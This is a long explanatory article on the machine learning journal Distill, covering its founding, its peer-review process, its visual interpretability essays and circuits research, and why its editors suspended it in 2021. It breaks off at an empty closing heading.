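# Distill's 2021 hiatus and the move of interpretability publishing to AI labs' own websites

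## What was Distill, and how did it work?

Distill was a free, web-only scientific journal about machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that people wrote. It published its first articles in 2016, and its volunteer editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021. It became the main home of illustrated essays on interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks compute and why they give the outputs they do. Neural networks are the large webs of trained numbers behind most modern AI. In December 2021 the AI company Anthropic began publishing similar work on its own website. Interpretability publishing had moved from a journal with outside reviewers to a site that a company runs largely for its own staff.

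### Papers, preprints and PDFs

Scientists normally publish through peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a manuscript to outside experts and can refuse to publish it. Peer review can stop false or unrepeatable results, and it gives junior researchers comments they might not get from anyone else. Distill's editors (2021) acknowledged both benefits in *Distill Hiatus*, the essay in which they suspended the journal. Review takes months, though, so many machine learning researchers also post a preprint, a manuscript released without waiting for review. Most preprints go on arXiv, a free server. DeepMind's *Distill*, a post by Google's London AI laboratory, lists the ways the field communicates, starting with journals and arXiv and continuing through code repositories and conferences to blog posts and podcasts.

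Papers still counted most towards a researcher's career, and they were published as PDFs. A PDF can hold a graph, but the reader cannot change the inputs and watch the curve move. In 2021 arXiv offered no way round this for articles made for the web. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) notes that arXiv has since begun to offer papers in HTML, the language of web pages. Authors who want interactive diagrams still have to work around its submission format, LaTeX, a typesetting system for print-style documents.

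Distill's alternative was the interactive article, a web page whose diagrams the reader can operate. One of the first, by Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson, was about t-SNE, a method for plotting data with many measurements per item in two dimensions. Such plots can mislead, because the clusters depend partly on settings that the researcher picked. In the article the reader moves sliders for those settings and sees the clusters change. *Distill* (DSHR's Blog, 2017), a post by a digital-preservation writer, reports that the examples still ran with the laptop's WiFi switched off, because the whole algorithm was in the browser. That made the article about as easy to archive as a PDF, at least in principle. However, anything that needed a data centre's computing power could not go on the page in that form.

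### The launch and the backers

Distill published four articles in 2016, before its formal launch on 20 March 2017. They covered t-SNE, attention (a mechanism by which a network concentrates on parts of its input), checkerboard patterns in machine-made images, and a network that imitates handwriting. Distill's founding editors were Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups.

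Distill's backers announced the journal in a set of posts. Carter and Olah (2017) wrote on Google's research blog that they were working with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research (the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator) and others. Brockman and Karpathy (2017) reported for OpenAI that Andrej Karpathy would sit on the steering committee and that Greg Brockman was helping to pay for a prize. DeepMind also sponsored the prize, and its researcher Shakir Mohamed joined the committee. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and open-science advocate who was also on the committee, wrote Y Combinator's announcement.

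The prize was legally and financially separate from the journal. Distill's prize page listed a $125,000 endowment from Olah, Brockman, Google's Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, with awards of about $10,000 for clear explanations published anywhere. It was less clear who paid the journal's running costs. A May 2017 post on DSHR's Blog reported finding no statement about the journal's funding and no sign that authors paid fees. The editors drew no salary from the journal.

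Distill launched in 2017, according to its launch posts, and was meant to publish both original research and exposition. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, promised both from the first day, and the journal's submission page listed novel results as a separate category. Oderinwale puts the launch in 2018 and describes the aim as clarifying existing findings without introducing new ones. The second error is easy to make, because the 2016 articles are mostly tutorials and so is much of what came later.

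### Research debt

Two days after the launch, Olah and Carter (2017) explained in *Research Debt* what they thought was wrong with the field. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra maintenance that hastily written code needs later. Olah and Carter argued that research builds up a similar debt when people publish discoveries without doing the work of making them understandable, which they called interpretive labour. This debt includes poor explanations, undigested ideas, clumsy notation and bad abstractions. The phrase "research debt" caught on well outside the journal. For example, *Distillation and Pedagogy*, a topic page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, opens by quoting the essay.

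There is a small piece of arithmetic underneath. Suppose N researchers are all trying to follow one another's work. Each writes one explanation, at a cost of *a*, and then has to understand the other N − 1 explanations, at a cost of *b* apiece. One person's total is

*a* + *b*(N − 1).

Only the second term grows with the field, so a writer's effort to lower *b* saves more time when there are more readers. In a group of 101 people, an extra hour of writing that saves each of the others five minutes saves more than eight hours in total. Olah and Carter gave the example of Olah's blog, where an average post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saved nearly 30 hours. Past a certain size, nobody can keep up with everyone else, and people specialize more narrowly.

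Olah and Carter did not measure the model's *a* or *b* for any real field, and they based their claim that machine learning was deep in research debt on their own experience. Others in the field shared this impression. Sam Greydanus, an outside author who published in the journal, wrote that he often learned as much from one Distill article as from ten conference papers (Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*).

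Their explanation of why nobody reduced research debt mattered more for the journal. They thought researchers' desire to make their work look difficult was only a minor factor. In their view, plenty of people wanted to write good explanations but had no career path for doing so, because colleagues did not regard explanation as a research contribution. They also thought that handing the job to less skilled writers would fail, since refining an idea could take as much understanding as finding it.

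### A journal as a source of credit

If the problem was a lack of academic credit, a journal might provide it. The editors later described Distill as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. It would accept work that conferences had no slot for, such as an explanation or a working diagram, while looking like any other journal to a hiring committee or a library. Carter and Olah registered it for an ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, and with CrossRef, through which publishers issue DOIs, the permanent identifiers that let papers cite each other reliably. The articles were peer reviewed and appeared in Google Scholar, which tallies citations.

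Some of this was paperwork. In June 2018, the publishing executive Kent Anderson pointed out in The Scholarly Kitchen that thousands of magazines have an ISSN and that it confers no authority. He was right about the ISSN, but the registrations did make Distill's articles citable in the ordinary way, which blog posts generally are not. The theory also depended on persuading universities, which was harder, and in 2017 nobody could know whether that would happen.

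The same reasoning lay behind the journal's strictest rule, on dual submission. The editors would consider only articles that differed substantially from anything formally published elsewhere, and they were wary of material that had already come out informally. They did not want Distill to be seen as a place for blog posts accompanying arXiv papers. On the journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, they complained that people with unconventional work had to write a "proxy paper" to get credit, which doubled the work. A Distill article was supposed to be the paper itself, so its author could not also send the same material to a conference for a second line on the CV.

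### Why a neutral venue

Olah had a further reason, the one most relevant to what happened after 2021. He already had a famous blog, with more than two million reads and some posts on university reading lists. In a farewell post, Olah (2017) explained why he would stop writing about deep learning there. Part of the reason was personal. He had come to feel that explaining other people's discoveries was second-class work, and he wanted to build somewhere that treated it as first-class. He also argued that a personal blog gives most of the credit to its owner, whoever else did the work, and that a company's blog is no better because it shuts out collaborators from other organisations and tends to play down individual contributors. A journal, in his view, lists every author's name and affiliation at the top and otherwise draws little attention to itself.

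He offered no evidence beyond experience, but corporate announcements can make it hard to tell who did what. The journal made the same case to prospective authors on its submission page, contrasting its neutral platform with a personal website, where outside contributors may get less credit.

Carter and Olah called Distill an independent organisation, but Anderson could find no legal entity behind it, and Google owned the web domain. He also counted 21 Google employees among the 26 authors to date, though he was counting bylines, including six for Olah, so the figure overstates how many different Google people were involved. The editors did not answer his emails. On this evidence, Distill was neutral only in form. Anyone could submit, and the page credited every author alike, but the people who ran the journal and wrote most of it in its first two years shared an employer. The formal neutrality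 still had some value, because it gave outside co-authors a citable publication under a name that was not Google's. Anderson's more serious charge, that Distill was a vanity journal, concerns how its editors handled their own conflicts of interest, which became one of their reasons for stopping.

### One submission, from repository to reader

*A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes*, by Görtler, Kehlbeck and Deussen (2019), is an example of the interactive articles Distill was built to publish. A Gaussian process is a way of fitting curves to data that also estimates how uncertain the fit is at each point. Readers can drag handles to reshape a probability distribution, then click data points on and off and watch the range of possible curves narrow around them.

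Authors wrote a Distill article in HTML with the journal's template and put it in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code together with every past version of it. They could keep the repository private as long as the journal's reviewers had access. They submitted the article by emailing the editors, and only complete drafts counted as submissions. While they kept revising, Distill's software rebuilt the page from the latest version and served it at a password-protected address, so colleagues could try the diagrams before publication.

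An editor first judged whether the piece suited the journal, which took roughly one to four weeks. If it did, the editor chose outside reviewers with the expertise the article needed. This stage took about one to three months, depending heavily on how quickly the authors responded. An editor who was an author, or who could not be objective, had to step aside for an acting editor from the research community who was at arm's length from the authors. The reviewers wrote their comments as GitHub issues, the numbered discussion threads that programmers use to report bugs.

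Distill's reviewers assessed whether an article advanced the research community's dialogue, communicated outstandingly well, and showed scientific integrity. Their worksheet turned these criteria into eleven questions scored from 1 to 5. One covered the significance of the contribution, and five covered communication, including the quality of the diagrams and how readable the article was given the difficulty of its topic. The other five covered support for the claims, candour about limitations, citations, how easily the results could be repeated or refuted, and overall intellectual honesty. Most of these last five would be familiar to a conference reviewer, but the weight on communication was unusual, as was the instruction to count a better explanation or a new visual tool as a research contribution in its own right. The worksheet did not ask reviewers to replicate the results themselves.

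The journal accepted four types of article: research, which reported new results; exposition, which covered tutorials, reviews and other treatments of existing work; occasional commentaries, modeled on *Research Debt*; and "resources and artifacts" such as datasets and tools. None had a word limit. The editors could publish some editorials, commentaries and invited pieces without peer review, and they promised to mark them. The earliest articles had only informal review because the journal had no written policy yet.

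When an article was published, its repository became public and moved to Distill's GitHub account. Readers could then see the drafts, the reviewers' objections and the authors' replies. The licence let anyone reuse the text and diagrams with attribution. Few venues in any science made this much of their record public. The record mostly covers accepted articles, however, because when a manuscript was rejected, its authors decided whether to release the reviews.

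Review continued after publication. Any reader could open an issue on GitHub, moderators supervised the discussion, and if an author ignored a serious objection, the editors could display it in the margin of the article. The Gaussian process article appeared on 2 April 2019, and the next day a reader complained about confusing notation for the training and test data. In September 2021, after the editors had stopped taking submissions, another reader noticed that the text mixed up "standard deviation" and "variance". In February 2024, nearly five years after publication, a third reader questioned the variances in one of the figures.

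All this took authors a lot of work. The submission page warned that an article often took 100 hours or more, which was consistent with the 50 to 200 hours Olah had spent on each of his blog posts. Greydanus, who wrote about reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), advised others to allow about twice the time of a conference paper for the writing and about twice again for the review. He started over a couple of times and changed his imagined reader from one of his professors to a smart undergraduate. He credited the editors, who worked unpaid in the evenings, with teaching him much of the craft. He observed that many conference papers propose a fix for some shortcoming of earlier work and prove it with a table of scores. Distill's research articles seemed to him more like natural science. His example was *Activation Atlas*, in which Carter, Olah and colleagues observed the features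 that an image-recognition network had learned, guessed at what they did, and then tested the guesses.

### The count in August 2018

*Distill Update 2018* (Distill's editors, 2018) reported that, a little over a year after its launch, the journal had published 12 papers, including the essay on research debt. By then it had had over a million unique readers and more than 2.9 million views.

Distill's papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar. The editors estimated that this would put the journal in the top 2% of academic journals covered by Journal Citation Reports, a standard index, but called the comparison "somewhat unfair" because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers that matter. The average is also a poor guide to a typical Distill paper, since one or two popular articles could account for a large part of the roughly 276 citations the twelve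 papers received in all.

The readership figures are harder to dismiss, though they count visits and don't measure how much readers understood. A better sign of engagement was the use of in-browser notebooks, linked from some articles, where readers could rerun and alter the experiments. Over 6,000 people had opened one, though this was only around 3% of those who viewed the articles in question.

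Distill published about thirty articles in total, excluding editorials and counting each thread, a growing collection of short pieces on one topic, as a single article. The editors wrote in 2018 that they had worried about the low volume and decided that a small "bespoke" journal was fine so long as the work was outstanding.

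## Why did visual interpretability research appear there?

Distill covered machine learning in general, but between 2017 and 2021 a small group of researchers published a connected series of interpretability essays there. Chris Olah co-wrote all of them. Most of the essays examine one Google image classifier, GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories such as "Labrador retriever".

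The classifier has layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the results and passes the total on if it is above zero. Researchers say that the neuron "fires" when this happens, and they call the total its activation. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 distinct neurons. Its designers did not decide what any of them should respond to, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

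### The essays

The simplest experiment is to search a large collection of photographs for the ones that make a neuron fire most, but those photographs may have several things in common, and it is hard to tell which of them matters. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) instead generated a picture for each neuron, so anything in the picture was there because it made the neuron fire more. Their software started from random noise, worked out how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron, altered the image accordingly, and repeated this 2,560 times.

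The core idea, adjusting an image step by step until it excites a chosen neuron, dated from 2009. On its own it works badly, because it tends to produce speckle that excites the neuron but looks like nothing recognisable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reduced the speckle by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that withstood these changes survived. They also adjusted the image's coarse and fine patterns equally instead of working pixel by pixel. Even then, a single picture could mislead. For one neuron, the software drew what seemed to be the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they made it produce several different pictures, some showed only fur, which suggested that the neuron didn't need eyes. Photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog.

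In March 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues built interfaces out of these pictures in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Researchers normally identify a neuron by an index number, which means nothing to a reader. These interfaces showed the neuron's picture instead, so the list of neurons firing at one spot in a photograph became a row of small images, such as a floppy ear, a snout and some fur. They combined the pictures with attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to the network's answer. They calculated this by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer changes as the activation rises. In their main example, readers can see that the network detects a dog's floppy ears and that the ears make "Labrador retriever" more likely.

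A year later, in *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) moved from single neurons to the patterns that many neurons form together. They averaged similar patterns, generated a picture for each average, and arranged the pictures as a map. Its regions show electronics, buildings, food, animal ears and watery backgrounds. Each picture is labeled with the category it most supports, and larger pictures represent more common patterns.

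In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) turned to the connections between neurons. It claimed that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle. It also claimed that weights connect these features into circuits that carry out recognisable computations, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In one circuit, a neuron detects cars by firing when there are windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

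"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its claims speculative and compared them with those of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 got two things right about cells and a third badly wrong. It described its evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal, since that evidence came from a couple of simple features seen in several image classifiers. The essay nevertheless launched the Circuits thread, the series of articles from which mechanistic interpretability grew. This branch of the field tries to reverse engineer a network's internal parts into algorithms a person can follow.

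In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same tools to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they described neurons that respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One fires at photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the written word "spider". They also found that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when they taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to it. More careful wording of the candidate captions makes this mistake much rarer, so it is weaker evidence of confusion than it first seemed. Even with these tools, Goh and colleagues could not find a San Francisco neuron, although CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco.

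### Too many pictures for a PDF

The evidence in these essays is pictures, more of them than a conference paper can hold. *Feature Visualization* had an appendix with a picture for each of GoogLeNet's feature detectors. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a later article in the Circuits thread, covers 1,056 neurons. One generated picture and a dozen photographs for each would come to more than 13,000 images. A PDF has room for only a few neurons, and the reader has to trust that the author hasn't picked only the ones that look good.

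Weights are harder to show on a page than neurons. First-layer weights are fairly easy to read because they apply directly to the colours of pixels, but weights in later layers apply to other neurons, so readers can't interpret them without knowing what those neurons do. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared the generated pictures of neurons to variable names in a computer program. A programmer can follow code whose variables have names like "wheel" and "window", but would struggle if every name were like "4b:409". In InceptionV1, a five-by-five grid of weights connects some pairs of neurons, and readers can make sense of it only beside pictures of both neurons.

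Interactive diagrams also let authors show the main details first and keep the rest available to readers who want them. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated that a person would need hours to go through all the detectors that slightly affect one classification, so their diagrams show the main ones. A reader can hover over part of a photograph to see which categories it supports, or click on a detector to trace what feeds into it and what it feeds.

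Any website could have hosted these pages, including Olah's own blog, but Distill offered academic credit and editors who would consider articles on unusually small subjects. This mattered because studying a network neuron by neuron produces findings too narrow for an ordinary paper. It also helped that two of the main authors, Olah and Carter, had founded the journal with this kind of work in mind.

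### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The narrowest of these subjects was ten neurons in one early layer, 3b. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected to spend a week on them for *Curve Detectors* but spent months. They chose these neurons because researchers disagreed about whether neurons had meanings at all. Some assumed that networks contain detectors for ears or wheels, while others suspected that such neurons responded to texture or something else that happened to accompany ears and wheels. Curves were a useful test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which almost everyone agreed networks detect, and because researchers can easily draw artificial ones.

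A curve detector is a neuron that fires when its patch of the image contains a curve facing a particular way. Each of the ten neurons responds to a different orientation, and together they cover most orientations. Their responses change little with brightness, colour or texture. The network learned to detect curves while being trained only to classify photographs.

The first evidence was the generated pictures, which always showed curves, even when Cammarata, Goh and colleagues made the software vary them as much as possible. If a neuron had two unrelated triggers, the pictures would probably have revealed both. However, a generated picture shows only what excites a neuron most, and the neuron could be responding to something else when it fires weakly.

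"Curve Detectors" used real photographs to check whether certain neurons respond to curves, focusing on one labelled 3b:379, which fires in about 11% of cases. The paper samples images at random from every level of activation and arranges them in a "quilt". The images that excited the neuron most had clear curves facing the right way, and images with flawed curves excited it a little. Images near zero had mostly straight lines, and those that inhibited it most had curves facing the wrong way. Many of the strongest images were of clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. But readers can click on the quilt to see what in each photograph drove the neuron, and these pictures show the curves.

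Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. His labels matched the neuron's responses well where it fired strongly, but he had seen no curve in many of the images where it fired weakly. The attribution pictures revealed faint curves in a lot of these. After staring at curves for so long, he could no longer tell faint ones from afterimages, and the team suggested that the neuron was a "superhuman curve detector".

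This is the weakest step in the argument. The human judge, Cammarata, was a co-author, and when his labels conflicted with the neuron's response, the team tended to trust the neuron's response, based on pictures made from the network's own activity. The team did publish the unfavourable result that the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images Cammarata labelled as curves. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. When they weighted each image by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of its activity.

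Altered and artificial images allowed cleaner tests. When the team rotated photographs that excited one curve detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the next one started. They also drew thousands of curves, varying the angle and the tightness of the bend. Simple drawings with the right shape excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Drawings of sharp angles excited them less, and the response grew as the team rounded the angles into curves. The detectors were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations.

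The evidence so far concerns what the neurons respond to, while the weights show how they do it. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors largely out of simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When an early detector and a later one share an orientation, the positive weights between them form the shape of the curve, surrounded by negative or near-zero weights. In effect, the later neuron responds to a short piece of curve at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they suppress the later neuron. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes use the curve detectors, as one would expect if these really detect curves.

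As a last test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a replacement for InceptionV1's curve neurons. Using only their understanding of the algorithm, they wrote a short Python program that set the roughly 50,000 weights of a small network without training. Over a range of angles and radii, its curve neurons responded much like InceptionV1's, though colour and texture disrupted them more easily. The replacement shows that the algorithm they described is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses the same one. Checking that requires going back to InceptionV1's weights.

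A PDF could include some of these figures, but it would leave out the rest of the data around each one. On the web page, a reader could look at the random samples as well as the best ones, toggle between a photograph and its explanation, and compare how different neurons responded as an angle turned into a curve. Notebooks let readers reproduce many of the figures. Each neuron had a label, so a reader could also look it up in OpenAI Microscope, a public website with pictures for neurons in several networks.

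Readers could also see the two large gaps that the ten neurons leave in the circle of orientations. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues attributed these partly to other neurons that respond to curves in two directions at once. Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a layer's activity into more features than it has neurons, to find additional curve detectors that fill in earlier gaps. These detectors had gone unnoticed because no single neuron represents them.

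### The argument over qualitative evidence

Machine learning papers usually report a score, but seven kinds of evidence about ten neurons can't be added up into one. Interpretability researchers worried that without a score, others would not take them seriously. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues responded to this worry by drawing on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who described young sciences as lacking agreement on what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. They thought interpretability was at this stage. Ian Goodfellow, who had overseen the review of *Feature Visualization* as acting editor, had said in an interview that the field didn't "even have the right definitions".

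Researchers with a machine learning background wanted a benchmark that would rank interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction wanted studies of whether explanations helped users. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues thought both tests measure whether a method is useful, not whether its findings are true. They proposed treating a network as a biologist treats an organism, by making specific claims about it that experiments could refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In his 2020 talk, Olah gave the example of removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks, after which the network misclassified animals that faced right. Olah and his colleagues also pointed out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result, which Robert Hooke published as drawings of what he saw through a microscope, without a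 benchmark to confirm it.

The comparison with Hooke is encouraging but weak evidence, because many people have drawn things that turned out not to exist. The argument from prediction is much stronger, but it applies only to small circuits, and the researchers hoped to understand more than those. Olah reported in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well". Outsiders had no agreed way to check that number or to compare rival explanations of the same neuron, because the field had no common test for understanding one.

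The hand-built network came closest to such a test, but it took months of work on neurons that were unusually easy to study. Many others are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires at cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, which makes it very hard to read. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues called this a major challenge for the whole approach and had no solution for it.

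Neuroscientists had faced similar problems for decades, and they were some of the team's most useful critics. Varying an artificial stimulus and recording how a cell responds is a standard method for studying vision in animals. In 2019, for example, Brian Wandell pressed the team for not using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. Tuning curves became a central part of the case for curve detectors.

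### The Circuits thread

Distill's editors created the thread format partly because this research did not fit into full papers. A thread combined short articles with invited comments and a discussion channel. The editors described it as a cross between "a Twitter thread, an academic workshop, and a book of collected essays". They weren't sure it would work, and planned to try two threads before deciding whether to continue.

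The Circuits thread eventually contained nine short articles. *Zoom In* came first, followed by the guided tour of the first five layers, *Curve Detectors*, and an article on neurons that are rotated or otherwise transformed copies of each other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) covered neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network find an object's edge against a blurred background. The remaining four were *Curve Circuits*, a guide to visualising weights, an article on how related neurons gather in the same branch when a layer divides, and one on horizontal bands in the final layer's weights. Each article had its own DOI and was labelled early-stage exploratory research.

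Anyone could join the discussion on Slack and propose an article for the thread. The thread's existing authors decided whether to include it, and if they disagreed, an uninvolved editor would decide. Experts in neighbouring fields, such as neuroscience, were also invited to contribute critical commentary.

This process was already lighter than ordinary peer review. *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* each had an acting editor and list three reviews at the end. *Zoom In*, *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits* list none. They thank colleagues and Slack members for detailed feedback, which may have been just as thorough, but those people could not refuse publication. That power belonged to earlier authors, who at the start were the six people who had written *Zoom In*, all of them at OpenAI.

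In mid-2020 the Slack channel had more than 300 members, but only about 20 were active, and about ten, from several institutions, were working on circuits projects. By January 2021 it had more than 600 members. Little of the invited commentary appeared in the thread itself, whose nine entries are all articles. Readers learned of the neuroscientists' criticisms mainly through the acknowledgements and the experiments those criticisms had prompted.

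### Research from Google and OpenAI

The research came out of company labs from the beginning. It started with DeepDream, a 2015 Google project that produced psychedelic images by exaggerating whatever a network detected in a picture. In a Google research blog post with the same title as the Distill article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) presented the new work as a continuation of DeepDream. Google had also announced *Feature Visualization* on its blog the day it was published. Olah later moved to OpenAI, where his Clarity team produced the circuits research.

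Seven of the Circuits thread's nine listed authors were at OpenAI, which paid for their time, and *Zoom In* thanks the company for institutional support. Outsiders could use the tools because Google had released the code for generating the pictures. They could also follow the project as it happened, which was unusual for research inside a company. Publishing in the thread was harder for them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues thanked Stefan Sietzen, an active Slack member, for his detailed feedback and looked forward to seeing his work in the thread, but he is not among the nine authors.

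## Why did the editors stop in 2021?

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced that the journal was going on hiatus. It still had articles to publish. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 13 items in *Distill 2020* and ten in *Distill 2021*, and half of the 2021 items are from the Circuits thread. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement, arguing that the best things about Distill did not need a journal and often suffered from being in one.

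### What the editors announced

Distill's editors planned a one-year pause and said they might extend it indefinitely. They would take no new submissions but would continue with papers already under review. Existing threads could keep growing, and a few commentaries might still appear. Authors who wanted to write in the same style could use Distill's free template and publish on their own websites, or submit to VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI.

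Distill published two more articles after announcing the hiatus, and its front page lists them above the notice. Both introduce graph neural networks, which work on data made of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Presumably their authors had submitted them before July.

The editors never reopened submissions. Distill's home page now describes the journal as having "operated 2016-2021", though it still advertises $10,000 prizes. The submission page has detailed instructions for submitting an article, along with three notices of the indefinite hiatus.

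### The theory behind the journal

The editors had hoped that a journal would win academic credit for unconventional articles, and that this credit would encourage researchers to write more of them. By 2021 they no longer believed that either would happen.

The editors had come to think that the journal changed few minds about credit, because liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared and conservative ones were unmoved even when a journal had published it. Olah's career shows what they meant by a liberal institution. He dropped out of university, spent four years at Google Brain and then led OpenAI's interpretability team, according to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview released the month after the announcement. In 2017 he had written on his blog, colah, that excellent explainers could get "awesome jobs",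 though the route to them was unofficial and hard to see from outside. Some employers were rewarding explanation before Distill launched, so the journal had to persuade the others.

The editors gave no figures to support their change of mind. They did not report asking hiring committees or comparing their authors' careers with those of similar researchers. Four years and about thirty articles is also a small test of whether universities can change their habits. But few people had more reason to want the theory to be true, so the editors' decision to give it up is some evidence against it.

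They also concluded that Distill-style articles were rare because they took a lot of work and required someone skilled in both science and design, and that a lack of venues had little to do with it. Oderinwale similarly writes that each piece needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, which made the model hard to scale.

Effort and credit are harder to separate than this suggests. A researcher deciding whether to spend 100 hours on an article will ask what it would do for their career. Olah and Carter themselves made roughly this argument in *Research Debt*. Oderinwale still argues that academics are too busy for work that does not advance their careers, and that unless universities change their incentives, platforms like Distill will mainly attract people outside academia. The editors' experience is compatible with her argument if a small new journal could not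 offer enough credit to justify the work.

The editors thought Distill had done good by mentoring authors, giving away a template that many outsiders used, and encouraging a community. They also credited the articles written by people involved in the journal. None of this required a journal, and they now expected most authors to publish their own work and get comments from colleagues instead of formal review.

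### Mentoring authors and judging them

Most researchers who submitted to Distill could not design the kind of diagrams it was known for, so in its early years the editors helped them with the diagrams, prose and overall structure. *Distill Update 2018* estimated that this could take 20 to 80 hours per article. In 2021 the editors recalled spending more than 50 hours on some of the early ones. They did this work on top of their jobs as researchers.

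If each of the 12 papers published by August 2018 had taken 20 hours of mentoring, the total would be 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. At 80 hours each, it would be 960 hours, or 24 weeks. Two editors sharing the work over the journal's first hundred weeks or so would each have spent about one to five hours a week on it. The real figure could be lower, because the editors wrote many of the early articles themselves, or higher, because these totals leave out any help they gave to authors whose articles never appeared.

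Several editors burned out, and the editors put much of the blame on having conflicting goals. Five hours a week is a lot of unpaid work, but it probably doesn't explain the burnout on its own, since many volunteers manage that much for years, and the editors did not claim that it did.

The worst conflict was between helping an author and judging the result. An editor who had put 50 hours into a draft then had to decide whether Distill should publish it. The draft was by then partly the editor's own work, and rejecting it meant letting down someone the editor had encouraged for months. Authors sometimes offered co-authorship in return for this help, which would have been fair, but a co-author cannot also be the independent judge. Even if a colleague took over the decision, publishing the article would add to those with an editor's name on them, which critics were already complaining about.

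The editors had described this problem in their 2018 update, three years before they stopped. They called the double job of mentoring authors and evaluating their work "paralyzing", said that editors were severely over capacity, and admitted that some authors had gone through a slow and indecisive review. They ended the mentoring policy and began to assess complete drafts as submitted, though articles already in the queue stayed under the old rules. They hoped to find ways of helping many authors at once.

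They also planned to recruit more editors and expand slowly into other disciplines. Distill needed people who knew machine learning and cared about this style of writing, and very few people did both. Arvind Satyanarayan, who came from data visualisation, joined the team that year. The expansion never happened, and nearly everything on Distill's front page is still about machine learning.

The mentoring did not end with the policy. In 2021 the editors wrote that they had reduced it over time but that every article still took significant work. Greydanus wrote an article on value learning, in which a program estimates how much reward it can expect in the long run. He called the process "Type 2 fun", meaning unpleasant at the time and satisfying afterwards. He reread the standard textbook, watched a lecture course on YouTube and spent many hours at a whiteboard. He found parts of the work frustrating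 and painful, though he put most of that down to growing pains. He recommended the journal to others, but warned that anyone who approached it like a conference paper would be sad.

Olah is the article's only other author. Greydanus did not say how Olah became a co-author, and may have submitted the piece before the rules changed. Still, it looks a lot like the pattern the editors described, in which an editor's help grows into co-authorship. The editors also mentioned inviting some authors to become editors later, and Greydanus went on to help draft the hiatus announcement.

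By 2021 the editors had decided that submissions were a poor way to find people to mentor. Mentoring helps most at the start of a project, with a few people who share the mentor's interests. Distill's editors had to deal with everyone who submitted, often when the foundations of the article were already hard to change. Many authors also did not realise how much work remained.

The editors named two further causes of burnout. They had set a standard they could not sustain, so they always felt they were falling short, and they had never settled how much they owed each author. Since several volunteers had burned out, they inferred that the journal's structure was partly responsible. That is plausible, though several people with demanding research jobs and a second, unpaid one might burn out under any structure. The 2018 update is stronger evidence that the structure contributed, because in it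 the editors had already identified the conflict between mentoring and judging as a source of strain.

### The unawarded prize

The Distill Prize went wrong in a similar way. Distill had promised on its prize page to give awards every year from 2018, with decisions by the end of February. Olah had put in $25,000 of his own money, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also administered the prize, gave the same amount.

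By August 2018 the organisers had 59 submissions and had not awarded any prizes. Several submissions were lecture series with many hours of material, which nobody had expected or had a good process for judging. The editors also blamed their own perfectionism. They set a new target of Thanksgiving 2018. The prize page lists no winner, and the editors left the prize out of the hiatus announcement, so it is unclear whether anyone received the money.

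The late prize was an early sign that the people behind Distill took on more than they could finish at the standard they wanted, though the delay alone would not have closed the journal.

### Was Distill a Google journal?

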